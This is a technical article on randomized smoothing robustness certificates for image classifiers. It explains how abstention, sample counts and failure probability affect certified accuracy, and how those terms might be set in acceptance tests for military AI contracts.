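# Abstention and statistical confidence in randomized smoothing certificates as terms of military AI contracts

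## Smoothed classifiers, robustness certificates and acceptance tests

An image-recognition model assigns a label, such as "truck" or "tank", to a picture. An adversary can often make the model assign the wrong label by changing the picture too slightly for a person to notice. A military buyer of such a model, perhaps as part of a targeting aid, therefore has good reason to want proof that small changes will not alter the label. Randomized smoothing is a leading method for producing that proof for large models. The proof rests on a random sample, so it has a small chance of being false, and for some pictures the method gives no answer. Both features complicate writing the proof into a contract.

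### Adversarial perturbations and certificates

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that an attacker chooses in order to make a classifier report a different label. Attackers usually find one with much the same procedure that trains the model, but they adjust the picture instead of the model's weights, repeatedly nudging every pixel in the direction that makes a wrong label more likely. Many defences exist, but Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe them as rarely more than responses to particular attacks, and say the next attack can get around them. (Montague works at DST Group, Australia's defence research agency.) This is a serious weakness for a buyer because, as Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, when a model with such a defence survives an attack, the tester learns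 only that this one attack failed.

A certificate is a statement that the classifier gives the same answer for every perturbation below a stated size, including those from attacks nobody has invented yet. Deterministic certificates typically require access to the model's internals or a specially built network. Randomized smoothing requires only sending inputs to the model and reading its labels, so the buyer can run the certification while the supplier keeps its weights secret.

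### The vote and the radius

Randomized smoothing starts from an ordinary trained model, called the base classifier. A tester makes many copies of one picture and adds independent Gaussian (bell-curve) noise to every value in every copy. The noise level, σ, is the standard deviation of that noise. The base classifier labels each noisy copy. The smoothed classifier returns the label that the base classifier gives most often under this noise.

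The noise is heavy. Brightness runs from 0 to 255, which the formulas rescale to 0 to 1, so σ = 0.25 moves a typical value by about 64 levels. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) shows that certified results fall sharply when the base classifier has seen only clean pictures. Developers therefore train the model on noisy pictures or put a denoiser in front of it.

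Write p for the top label's probability under noise, that is, the share of all possible noisy copies to which the base classifier gives that label. Cohen and colleagues proved that, if p exceeds one half, the smoothed classifier keeps its answer for every perturbation shorter than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

R is the certified radius, measured as the Euclidean length of the perturbation (the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each value). Given a share p, Φ⁻¹ returns the point on the bell curve, in standard deviations above the mean, that has that share of the area below it. For one half it returns 0, and for 0.99 about 2.33. So with σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. The radius grows slowly as the vote approaches unanimity, from 0.32 at p = 0.9 to 0.77 at p = 0.999.

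The argument behind the formula is short. Move the picture by a perturbation of length d, and the whole cloud of noisy copies moves by d as well. Because the noise is wide, the new cloud overlaps heavily with the old one. The tester knows nothing about the base classifier except that it gives the top label on a share p of the old cloud, so the proof has to assume the worst about the remaining 1 − p: that those wrong labels sit exactly where the move does most damage. The move adds proportionally most copies at the points farthest along its own direction. The worst arrangement is therefore a flat boundary at right angles to the perturbation, with every wrong label on the far side. (The formal step is a version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result on the best test for telling two distributions apart.)

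A boundary that leaves a share p of the old cloud on the near side is Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations from the old centre. Moving the centre a distance d towards the boundary reduces that gap by d/σ standard deviations, so the top label keeps its majority until the centre reaches the boundary at d = σΦ⁻¹(p). In the worked example, a perturbation of length 0.3 leaves the top label at least 87% of the vote, and one of length 0.58 could reduce it to half. Cohen and colleagues also show that p alone supports no larger radius, because for any perturbation longer than R, some base classifier with the same original vote would have a different top label.

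This version of the formula treats all the other labels as one rival, so it needs p above one half. A fuller version also uses the runner-up's probability. Its radius is half of σ times the difference between Φ⁻¹ of the top probability and Φ⁻¹ of the runner-up's. A label with 45% of the vote and a runner-up at 15% gets a radius of 0.11 from the fuller formula and none from the simple one. However, the fuller version requires the tester to bound several probabilities at once, and Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* that earlier work did this incorrectly. A contract that names "randomized smoothing" without naming the formula leaves this choice to the supplier.

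### What a radius means in pixels

According to Cohen and colleagues, a perturbation of length 1.0 could change one pixel value by 255 levels, ten by 80 each, a hundred by 25 or a thousand by 8. At a radius of 0.58, those changes shrink to about 148, 47, 15 and 5 levels. A perturbation of that length spread evenly over every value of a colour picture 224 pixels square would change each value by less than half a brightness level.

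These changes are small, and a buyer should understand how small before paying for protection against them. A sticker that alters a thousand values by 100 levels each produces a perturbation of length about 12, roughly twenty times the radius in the example. As Cullen and colleagues note, this kind of guarantee is also unlikely to cover rotating or shifting the picture, because a small turn can change many pixel values at once.

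Raising σ allows larger certified radii but lowers ordinary accuracy. In *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025) started from a model with 88.6% accuracy on ImageNet, a public benchmark that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. With an established denoising method in front of it, the smoothed model correctly classified 69.6% of a sample of 250 clean pictures at σ = 1.0 and 46.8% at σ = 2.0.

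### Why p can only be estimated

No formula gives p, the share of noisy copies that a neural network would assign a given label, so the tester estimates it by drawing n copies (the sample count) and counting votes. Suppose 990 of 1,000 copies are labeled "truck". The true p might be 0.99, or it might be 0.98 with a lucky draw. The tester therefore uses a cautious lower bound on p in the radius formula instead of the observed share. If the bound is to be too high at most one time in a thousand, it is about 0.976, and the radius drops from 0.58 to 0.49. With 99,000 votes out of 100,000, the same calculation gives a radius of 0.57.

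Both awkward features come from this step. If only 520 of the 1,000 copies are classified as "truck", the lower bound falls below one half, so no radius can be certified and the classifier abstains, which means it refuses to answer or to certify. The bound also depends on a random draw, so it will sometimes be too high, which can make the certificate false. The failure probability, α, is the upper limit on the chance of such an error for one input, and the tester picks it in advance. Cohen and colleagues used α = 0.001 and 100,000 copies per picture.

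Processing that many copies is slow. Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet picture, and *RRISE* (2026) puts the time for all 50,000 pictures in the benchmark's usual test set at more than 1,500 GPU-hours, which is about the same rate. A test laboratory can spend that long on each picture, but a sensor in the field mostly can't, so an acceptance test may well use far more copies per picture than the product ever will in service.

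### Certified accuracy

A certificate covers only whether a label stays constant under small alterations to the picture, and a constant label can still be wrong. Cullen and colleagues give the example of a classifier that returns one fixed label with a probability of 0.75 whatever the picture shows. It is certified for every picture (with a radius of 0.17 at σ = 0.25) but is useless. A certificate also does not show whether somebody has already altered the picture. An alteration smaller than the radius does no harm, because the label is the one the clean picture would have received, but after a larger alteration the attacker's chosen label can itself be certified.

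Researchers deal with the first problem by scoring against known labels. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test inputs that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Wrong labels, smaller radii and abstentions all count as failures. Calculating certified accuracy requires knowing the correct labels, so it is measured on a test set and can't be obtained from an individual certificate in the field.

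The table below compares the ImageNet results of Cohen and colleagues, the historical reference point, with more recent ones. Cohen and colleagues used 500 pictures. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a classifier to withstand its denoiser's mistakes. Each cell gives certified accuracy, with accuracy on clean pictures in brackets.

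| Radius | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% (67%) | 74% (79%) |
| 1.0 | 37% (57%) | 64% (79%) |
| 2.0 | 19% (57%) | 40% (68%) |
| 3.0 | 12% (44%) | 29% (68%) |

The progress is real, but the table makes it look more precisely measured than it is. Hedayatnia and colleagues tried to certify only 100 ImageNet images and succeeded on 74, which is compatible with a true rate of about 64% to 82%. An earlier denoising method scored 68% at radius 0.5, and a sample of 100 is too small to establish that the new method is better. Stronger base models probably also account for much of the gain since 2019. Better training methods without a pretrained denoiser reached 56% to 59% at the same radius, according to the comparison in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025). All of these results are for photographs of subjects such as dogs and mushrooms, so a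 buyer would have to measure how they carry over to overhead or infrared imagery.

Deterministic certificates are the obvious alternative to smoothing. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reports certified accuracy of 56% for smoothing and 35% for a deterministic method at the very small radius of 0.14. The two methods used different network architectures, so the gap is only a rough guide. Smoothing also needed 2,000 runs of the model per picture, compared with one for the deterministic method.

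### From certificate to acceptance test

An acceptance test decides whether a buyer takes delivery of a product. The contract sets the test conditions and the pass mark in advance, and the buyer accepts or rejects the product based on the result. Certified accuracy seems to suit such a test because the contract can specify a radius, a set of labelled pictures and a required percentage. That still leaves three choices open, each of which can change whether the same product passes.

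One contract term is how to count abstentions. In experiments by Shpilevskiy and colleagues at σ = 2.0, the established denoising method had an accuracy of 46.8% on clean pictures but a certified accuracy of only 26.8% at radius zero, where a correct answer needs only a decisive vote. The most likely source of the 20-point gap is pictures on which the right label got the most votes without a clear majority. A supplier would like to quote the first number, but a buyer who treats every abstention as a failure would hold the supplier to the second.

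The parties must also agree on a failure probability. *LipNeXt* (2026), a paper on deterministic certificates, argues that even a false-certificate rate below 0.1% makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical work, where guarantees must be absolute. That seems too strict for an acceptance test, whose result is estimated from a limited set of pictures and can easily be off by several percentage points. The objection is stronger when someone is about to act on a single certificate.

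Somebody also has to decide beforehand what happens when a classifier abstains. Zargarbashi and colleagues describe the standard practice as relying on a prediction if it has a certificate at the required radius and abstaining otherwise. In their ImageNet run, smoothing certified 70% of pictures at radius 0.14, so an operator following that rule would have had no usable answer for the other 30%.

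## How a smoothed classifier decides to answer or abstain

A tester can only estimate the vote by sampling, so Cohen and colleagues wrote two procedures for running a smoothed classifier. PREDICT returns a label, and CERTIFY returns a label and a certified radius. Both can abstain, but they apply different tests, so one may answer on an input where the other abstains. A contract that lets the classifier "abstain on at most 5% of inputs" is therefore ambiguous unless it names the procedure.

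### PREDICT

PREDICT needs a picture, a noise level σ, a sample count n and a failure probability α. It then works as follows:

1. The base classifier labels n noisy copies of the picture.
2. PREDICT keeps the votes for the two most common labels and discards the rest.
3. It calculates how often a fair coin, tossed once for each remaining vote, would give a split at least this lopsided.
4. If that probability is α or less, PREDICT returns the leading label. Otherwise it abstains.

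The coin represents the case in which the two labels are equally likely under noise and the leader is ahead by luck. Statisticians call the comparison with the coin a binomial test, and it has to be two-sided because either label could have come out ahead.

If n = 100, α = 0.001 and all the votes go to "truck" or "tank", the leading class needs 67 votes, roughly a two-to-one majority, and PREDICT abstains at 66. A fair coin flipped 100 times splits 67 to 33 or wider about 0.09% of the time, just under the 0.1% limit, but it splits 66 to 34 or wider about 0.18% of the time. The required share falls as the sample grows, to 553 votes out of 1,000 and just under 52% of 10,000.

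PREDICT tests only the votes for the two most common labels. Suppose "truck" gets 45 votes, "tank" gets 15 and the other 40 are spread across other labels. A fair coin would almost never split 60 tosses as unevenly as 45 to 15, so PREDICT answers "truck" even though 55 of the 100 copies got some other label.

The failure probability α limits how often PREDICT returns an answer that differs from the smoothed classifier's true answer, but not how often it abstains. The literature sometimes confuses the two. For example, *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021) states that PREDICT abstains with probability at most α. A smaller α actually makes abstention more common, because the leading class then needs a wider margin.

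### CERTIFY

CERTIFY draws two separate batches of noisy copies:

1. The base classifier labels a small first batch, and CERTIFY takes the most common label as its guess. Cohen and colleagues used 100 copies here.
2. The base classifier labels a much larger second batch (100,000 copies in their experiments), and CERTIFY counts the votes for the guessed label.
3. From that count it calculates a lower bound on the label's true share of the vote. The bound is the share at which a count this high or higher would turn up with probability α.
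4. If the bound is above one half, CERTIFY returns the label and the radius that the bound supports. Otherwise it abstains.

The classifier uses one batch of samples to pick a label and a second to estimate that label's share of the votes. If it used the same batch for both, a label that led by chance would tend to have its share overestimated. Picking the wrong label doesn't weaken the guarantee, because that label will almost certainly fail to reach a majority in the second batch, and the classifier will then abstain.

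With a second batch of 100 copies and α = 0.001, the guessed label needs 66 votes. That is one fewer than PREDICT requires when only two labels get votes, because the first batch has already fixed which label is being tested. More importantly, unlike PREDICT, CERTIFY needs a majority of *all* the votes, so a label with 45% will practically never get a certificate, however many copies the tester draws.

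A lower bound just above one half also certifies only a small radius. If "truck" gets 600 of 1,000 votes, that is easily enough for PREDICT to answer, but CERTIFY's lower bound is only about 0.55, which gives a radius of 0.03 at σ = 0.25. A radius of 0.5 would require 991 votes.

The sample count also limits the radius, because even a unanimous vote leaves some doubt about the true share. At σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001, the largest radius CERTIFY can return is 0.38 from 100 copies, 0.62 from 1,000, 0.80 from 10,000 and 0.95 from 100,000. If a product has time for only 100 copies, no classifier can meet a contract requirement of 0.5 at that noise level.

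### Withholding the answer or the certificate

PREDICT abstains when the votes don't show which label leads, so there is no answer to give. CERTIFY abstains when the votes don't show that the guessed label has a majority, but one label may still clearly lead, and a product could display that label without a certificate. The parties can settle in the contract whether it should.

A missing certificate also doesn't mean that an attack exists. Cohen and colleagues constructed a smoothed classifier that gives the same answer for every input, yet its certified radius at one input can be arbitrarily close to zero. The formula uses only the vote share at that input, which is barely over half.

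Published descriptions conflate the two rules. *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees* (2024) describes certification as applying PREDICT's test to the first batch and abstaining if no label clearly leads, whereas the original CERTIFY uses the first batch only to pick the label. A label with a true share of 60% against a single rival would easily pass the original CERTIFY with 100,000 copies, but with 100 copies in the first batch, the extra test would make the classifier abstain about nine times in ten. So two suppliers could each claim to have implemented CERTIFY and report very different abstention rates for the same model.

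How a test should treat abstentions depends on its purpose. *Robust Privacy* (2026) counts every abstention when it reports certified radii, because omitting these failures would overstate the guarantee. When the same paper measures resistance to attacks that extract private information, it makes the classifier always return a label, since otherwise an attack could fail only because the classifier abstained. A buyer watching a supplier's demonstration against adversarial images should check whether abstentions are making attacks fail, even if the supplier did not intend this.

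A product can also be built to abstain rarely, even though many of its answers have no certificate. *Robust and Accurate* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022) combines a smoothed classifier with a more accurate ordinary one and adds a selector that sends each picture to one of them. The ordinary model's answers carry no guarantee. The system abstains only if the selector produces no clear choice and the two models disagree. One version reached 80% accuracy on ImageNet, but the selector certifiably sent only 45% of the pictures to the smoothed classifier. A buyer therefore can't infer from a low advertised abstention rate how many answers have a certificate.

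### The ImageNet experiment

Cohen and colleagues ran PREDICT on ImageNet at σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001 with three sample counts. In the table, an answer "matches" if it is the label the smoothed classifier would truly give. They took that to be the most common label among 100,000 copies.

| Copies (n) | Right, matches | Right, no match | Wrong, matches | Wrong, no match | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
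| 100 | 65% | 0% | 23% | 0% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 0% | 28% | 0% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 0% | 30% | 0% | 1% |

The paper is inconsistent about the abstention rate at n = 10,000. The text of its appendix gives 4%, while the table in that appendix and the main text both give 1%. The rate for n = 1,000 is 4%, so that figure was probably copied from the wrong row, and 1% is the number to use.

The two "no match" columns are zero to the nearest percentage point, so almost all of PREDICT's wrong labels came from the smoothed classifier itself rather than from sampling error. Drawing more copies would not have corrected them.

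Using more copies reduced abstentions, but most of the extra answers were wrong. Between n = 100 and n = 10,000, abstentions fell by 11 points, while right answers rose by 4 and wrong answers by 7. Accuracy among the pictures that got an answer fell from about 74% to about 70%. Cohen and colleagues conclude that using 100 copies loses little accuracy, which is fair if an abstention is as bad as a wrong answer. For a targeting aid, a wrong answer is probably worse, which makes the smaller sample look even better, because it withheld nearly two wrong answers for every right one.

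### Why a classifier abstains

An abstention can be caused by the noise sample, the model or the input image. The screen shows the same result in each case, but each cause has a different remedy.

Too small a sample is the easiest cause of abstention to fix. If a label truly has 60% of the vote against a single rival, PREDICT abstains about nine times in ten with 100 copies and about once in a thousand with 1,000. Closer votes need many more copies. At 52% against 48%, PREDICT has an even chance of answering only with about 6,800. CERTIFY can also fail because its first batch is too small. In the 60% case, it picks the wrong label about a quarter of the time with ten copies in that batch and 2% of the time with a hundred.

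A base classifier that performs badly under noise is a harder problem, because extra copies only give a more precise measure of its weakness. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) gives an example from computer networks, not imagery. Two language models labelled written summaries of network traffic as normal or as some type of attack. In one dataset, each summary had 25 features, and an attacker could directly set 14 of them, such as the port number. Li ran a version of CERTIFY with 200 copies per input. The models abstained on 68% and 44% of inputs when noise was added to all 25 features, but on 8% and 14% when it was added only to the 14 that an attacker could set.

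It would be easy to credit the choice of features for this, but most of the gap came from training. Li had trained both models with noise in the 14 features only, so noise in the other 11 was new to them. On these mismatched models, all-feature noise gave certified accuracy of just 4% and 22% at a radius of 0.05. Separate models trained with all-feature noise reached 57% and 64%, not far below the 76% and 68% for the narrower noise. (The narrower noise also buys a narrower certificate, which covers changes to those 14 features and nothing else.)

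On a second dataset, of traffic from internet-connected devices, the models abstained on 78% and 60% of inputs even with the narrower noise. When Li doubled the number of noisy examples in the training data, the rates fell to 12% and 3%. By contrast, raising the number of votes from 200 to 1,000 reduced abstention by at most 6 percentage points in any of the six combinations of model and dataset that Li tried. Doubling the noisy examples didn't always help, since it raised one model's abstention rate on the first dataset from 8% to 16%.

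These figures are rough. Li certified between 120 and 168 inputs per dataset, and one model's abstention rate is 14% in one table and 23% in another for what appear to be the same settings. The large effects, however, far exceed that discrepancy. The device data also show that a model can abstain on many inputs it would have labeled correctly. Before the extra training, the model that abstained on 78% of inputs had the correct label as its top choice on 36% of all inputs. It answered only 22%, so on at least 14% of all inputs it abstained even though its top choice was correct.

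Some pictures are ambiguous. Fischer and colleagues applied smoothing to segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel of a scene, and found that abstentions clustered where objects of different classes meet. On street scenes, one of their certified models abstained on 6% of pixels and still labelled 88% correctly, against 89% for the same base model without smoothing. Almost all the pixels it abstained on were ones that the base model got wrong or that the benchmark doesn't score. For a classifier that labels whole pictures, the equivalent might be a truck parked half behind a tank. Abstaining is correct there, because neither a larger sample nor better training will produce a single right label for that picture.

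A tester can distinguish these causes fairly easily by rerunning the abstained pictures with ten or a hundred times as many copies, which identifies the ones that only needed a larger sample. If the remaining pictures make up a large share of the test set and look ordinary to a human analyst, the model is probably the cause, and the supplier should retrain it.

### Certifying before purchase and certifying in use

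*Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) distinguishes offline certification, which measures a model on a held-out test set before deployment, from online certification, which runs on each input once the model is in use. The paper studies deterministic certificates, but the distinction applies equally to smoothing.

Offline certification doesn't need to be fast. At 110 seconds per picture, a test set of 500 takes about 15 hours on a single graphics card of the kind Cohen and colleagues used. The result is a percentage that describes pictures like those in the test set. Lorenz and colleagues point out that it stops being informative if the field data differ from the test data, which is hard to rule out when an adversary has some control over what the sensor records. Even without an adversary, an operator can't tell from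 the percentage whether the picture on the screen is one of the certified ones.

Online certification answers that question, whatever the field data look like. But it delays the result for every picture, and the buyer needs a fallback whenever the classifier abstains. The delay is the main obstacle. Lin and colleagues note that certification usually takes 10,000 to 100,000 runs of the model per input, and that small devices in the field lack the hardware to do those runs in parallel. Labelling every pixel is even slower. Fischer and colleagues needed at least 70 seconds for one high-resolution street scene, using only 100 noisy copies.

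The obvious compromise is to run CERTIFY on the test set before purchase and PREDICT in service. The operator then gets a label quickly but no radius. PREDICT took Cohen and colleagues 0.15 seconds per picture with 100 copies, against 15 seconds with 10,000. However, it abstains more often with the smaller sample. On ImageNet the abstention rate was 12% with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000, and an adversary may be able to push it higher. An acceptance test run only with large samples would not reveal the higher abstention rate, so the test should include PREDICT at the sample count that the product will use in the field.

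Newer methods can certify an input during use with fewer copies. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) fixes the required radius in advance and stops drawing copies once the evidence is decisive either way. It needed an average of 531 copies to settle a radius of 0.5 and 2,130 for a radius of 2, where an earlier adaptive method needed 1,976 and 4,623. It relies on bounds that remain valid however often the tester checks them. The bound in CERTIFY doesn't have this property, so a supplier can't keep adding copies until a picture passes, because each extra check raises the chance of passing by luck. The savings from stopping early are averages and vary by picture. As *RRISE* notes, methods of this type use fewer copies on easy inputs and more on ambiguous ones, so the operator would probably wait longest for the pictures that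 are hardest to judge.

Zargarbashi and colleagues' standard procedure takes 2,000 runs per input, 50 to choose the label and 1,950 to certify it. After a one-time calibration, their substitute certificate replaces those 1,950 runs with one and keeps much of the certified accuracy. That would make it fast enough for many sensors. However, they describe its guarantee as marginal, which normally means that it holds on average over inputs and not for each one separately. This brings back part of the weakness of offline certification, since the reliability of an average over calibration pictures depends on how closely those pictures resemble what the sensor records in the field.

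## What the failure probability promises and how small it should be

If a test report states that a classifier ran with α = 0.001, the chance of an error from judging the vote by a sample of noisy copies is at most 0.1% for each picture. This does not imply that 99.9% of the classifier's answers are right, or that 99.9% of its certificates are true.

### The event that α bounds

Cohen and colleagues proved a guarantee for each of their two procedures. Each guarantee covers a single picture chosen before the noise is drawn. The probability that PREDICT returns a label other than the smoothed classifier's true answer is at most α. The probability that CERTIFY issues a label and a radius, and that the smoothed classifier gives some other answer inside that radius, is also at most α. In both cases only the noise is random, while the picture, the model and σ are fixed.

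α does not limit how often PREDICT abstains. If the true vote on a picture is 50.1% to 49.9%, PREDICT with 100 copies abstains about 99.9% of the time. Fischer and colleagues correctly state that α limits the chance of returning a class when the model should have abstained, but an earlier sentence in their paper mistakenly calls α a limit on abstention.

α also doesn't limit the chance that the label is wrong, because the guarantee covers only whether the procedure's answer matches the one the smoothed classifier would give after infinitely many noisy copies. PREDICT mislabelled 23% of ImageNet pictures with 100 copies without violating that guarantee.

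### Errors among the certificates issued

For CERTIFY, α limits the chance that the procedure both issues a certificate and is wrong. A buyer would probably rather know what share of the issued certificates are false, which can be much larger than α.

Suppose a tester runs CERTIFY on 10,000 pictures with α = 0.001, and it issues certificates for 12% of them. Each run has at most a 0.001 chance of producing a false certificate, so the expected number of false certificates is at most 10. That is at most about 0.8% of the 1,200 certificates issued, or about eight times α. In general, this ceiling is α divided by the share of pictures that receive a certificate. If 70% received one, it would be 0.14%.

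The extreme case is a picture with a truly tied vote. CERTIFY abstains on it almost every time, but any certificate it does issue rests on an overestimate. The error rate among certificates issued for that picture is therefore 100%, even though α = 0.001 still holds.

Published wording makes this easy to miss. Fischer and colleagues write that if CERTIFY returns a class and a radius, then the guarantee holds with probability 1 − α, which reads like a statement about issued certificates. Cohen and colleagues put the "if" inside the probability, writing that with probability at least 1 − α, if CERTIFY returns a class and a radius, then both are correct. Only the second statement follows from the proof, so an operator looking at a certificate can't claim to be 99.9% sure of it. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* makes the same point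 about confidence intervals in general, which guarantee nothing about an individual estimate once it has been made.

### How far off a false certificate is

When a lucky draw pushes the lower bound above the true share, the overshoot is usually tiny. For a picture with a true share of 0.9 and σ = 0.25, the true radius is 0.320. With 100,000 copies, even a one-in-a-million draw gives a radius of about 0.323, less than 1% too large. The overshoot can be larger with fewer copies. With 100 copies, all of them vote for the top label about once in 38,000 runs, and CERTIFY then returns a radius of 0.375, 17% too large.

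An inflated radius is also often still true, because the formula assumes the worst possible arrangement of wrong labels, and real networks seldom have one that bad. Cohen and colleagues attacked certified ImageNet pictures and changed the label on 17% of them with perturbations 1.5 times the certified radius, and on 53% at twice the radius. These results suggest that most labels don't flip just outside the certified radius, although a failed attack doesn't prove that a picture is safe.

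A false certificate does harm only if an adversary alters that particular picture in a direction that changes the label, by an amount between the true radius and the stated one. A wrong answer from PREDICT can do harm without an adversary, because the wrong label goes straight to the operator. This is a reason to set the two failure probabilities separately.

### The Clopper–Pearson bound

CERTIFY's lower bound is the one-sided form of the Clopper–Pearson interval, which statisticians have used since 1934. The bound is the true share that would produce a count at least as high as the observed one with probability α.

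The simplest case is a unanimous vote. A label with true share p wins all n votes with probability pⁿ, so the bound is α^(1/n), the value of p at which pⁿ = α. With 100,000 copies and α = 0.001, the bound is 0.99993 and the radius is 3.81σ. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) gives the same figure to four decimal places. Cohen and colleagues say that a radius of 4σ takes roughly 100,000 copies, but the formula gives about 218,000, so their figure is right only as an order of magnitude.

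The bound is cautious because a vote count is a whole number. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems* illustrates this with two copies and α = 0.05. The bound is 0 if neither copy votes for the label, 0.025 if one does and 0.224 if both do. If the true share is above 0.224, no outcome can produce an overestimate, so the failure probability is zero instead of 5%. The same happens at realistic sizes. With 100 copies and α = 0.001, the bound never exceeds 0.933, so a picture with a true share above that can't receive an inflated radius.

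No fixed rule can give a tighter bound at the same α. The paper gets a tighter one by adding a random number to the calculation, which brings the failure probability to exactly α for every true share. For a unanimous vote of 100,000, this raises the radius only slightly, from 3.81σ to a typical 3.84σ. But two runs with identical votes can then yield different radii, and a supplier could quietly repeat the random draw until it liked the result. For an acceptance test, the ordinary bound is probably worth the small loss in radius.

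### The price of a smaller α

The table shows the largest radius that CERTIFY can return at σ = 0.25, which it does when every copy votes the same way.

| Copies (n) | α = 10⁻³ | α = 10⁻⁶ | α = 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| 10,000 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| 100,000 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.88 |

When all 100,000 copies agree, making α a million times smaller reduces the radius by about 7%, from 3.81σ to 3.53σ, with 3.64σ at α = 10⁻⁶. When all 100 of 100 copies agree, it reduces the radius by about 40%. A smaller α also reduces the radius less with more copies when the vote is not unanimous. If 99% of 100,000 copies agree, the radius falls from 0.573 at α = 10⁻³ to 0.568 at 10⁻⁶. If 99% of 1,000 copies agree, it falls from 0.49 to 0.46. Cohen and colleagues varied α on ImageNet and found that certified accuracy was not very sensitive to it.

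A tester can also keep the same radius at a smaller α by using more copies. Because the bound for a unanimous vote depends on α only through log(1/α)/n, moving from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ takes exactly twice as many copies, and moving to 10⁻⁹ takes three times as many. The 15-hour test on 500 ImageNet pictures would then take 30 or 46 hours, which is a short time for a laboratory.

In the field, where PREDICT might run on 100 copies, a smaller α leads to more abstentions. If only two labels get votes, the leading label needs 67 votes out of 100 at α = 10⁻³, 75 at 10⁻⁶ and 81 at 10⁻⁹. On a picture whose true vote is 70% to 30%, raising the threshold from 67 to 75 raises the abstention rate from about 22% to about 84%. The effect is much smaller with larger samples. With 10,000 copies, lowering α from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ raises the required share only from just under 52% to about 52.5%.

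### Estimators that need fewer copies

The usual sample of 100,000 copies is often much larger than necessary. If the true share is 0.5 and the question is whether it exceeds 0.4, *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems* calculates that 1,000 copies reduce the chance of a wrong decision to about two in a billion. Stopping early without breaking the guarantee is difficult, because an ordinary Clopper–Pearson bound uses the whole allowed failure probability the first time it is calculated, leaving none for a later check.

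The paper offers two ways to keep the total failure probability within α when the tester checks the votes repeatedly. In the first, the tester checks only when the number of copies reaches 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and assigns the checks a half, a sixth, a twelfth and so on of α, which add up to α. In the second, an imaginary gambler bets on each vote at odds that would be fair if the true share were some value p. A gambler in a fair game has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever multiplying the starting stake by 1,000. So if the gambler's wealth ever grows that much, the tester can rule out p at α = 0.001, however often the tester has looked. For α = 10⁻⁶ the wealth must grow a millionfold, which takes roughly twice as long because it grows exponentially.

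The betting method produced the reductions already mentioned for radii of 0.5 and 2. At a radius of 1.25, it needed an average of 2,169 copies, against 3,593 for the earlier adaptive method. To estimate the share itself to within 0.01, the new methods needed about 200,000 copies and the earlier one about 770,000. All of these results are for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of very small pictures in ten categories, and they count the copies needed for a yes-or-no decision about one radius. A buyer who wants the largest radius each picture will support still needs a large sample.

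Delattre and colleagues study the fuller radius formula, which also uses the runner-up's probability. A tester who bounds the probabilities of all 1,000 ImageNet classes at once has to divide α by 1,000, so an overall α of 0.001 becomes 10⁻⁶ per class. Earlier work divided it by two, counting only the leader and the runner-up, but the tester doesn't know in advance which class is the runner-up. Delattre and colleagues give a counterexample in which this makes the true failure rate exceed the stated α. Their own method uses a first batch of copies to group the unlikely classes together, so that α is often divided among only a few groups. They criticise *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems*, among other papers, but its reported savings use the simpler one-rival formula and so should still hold.

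*Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (Liang, 2025) reports that its new bound gives a certified accuracy of 53.8% at every radius from 3.0 to 4.5, where the Clopper–Pearson method certifies nothing. Counting the runner-up's votes can't improve the bound when the vote is unanimous, because no fixed rule can then do better than α^(1/n). Dividing α among ten classes reduces the radius far too little to explain the gap. The new bound therefore very probably fails more often than the stated α allows at those radii. A supplier's unfamiliar estimator needs an independent check for this reason. A simple check is to run the estimator on simulated votes with a known true share and count how often its bound exceeds that share.

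### From one picture to a shift

A targeting aid that classifies ten pictures a minute makes 4,800 classifications in an eight-hour shift. At α = 0.001 the guarantee allows up to 4.8 sampling errors per shift on average. If the errors were independent and each picture had the full 0.001 chance of one, the chance of at least one in a shift would be 99%. In their work on segmentation, where each pixel is a separate test, Fischer and colleagues give the general rule that the chance of at least one error over N tests can be as high as N times α. To keep that chance below 1% over a shift, the buyer would need an α of about 2 × 10⁻⁶.

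On real pictures, PREDICT errs far less often than the failure probability allows. It returns the wrong label because of sampling only if the true runner-up wins the sample by a wide margin. When the true vote is 60% to 40% and PREDICT uses 100 copies, that happens about once in 22 million runs. At 80% to 20%, it practically never happens. Even when two labels are exactly tied in the true vote, each has only a 0.044% chance of winning the sample by a wide enough margin, so 4,800 such pictures would produce about two errors.

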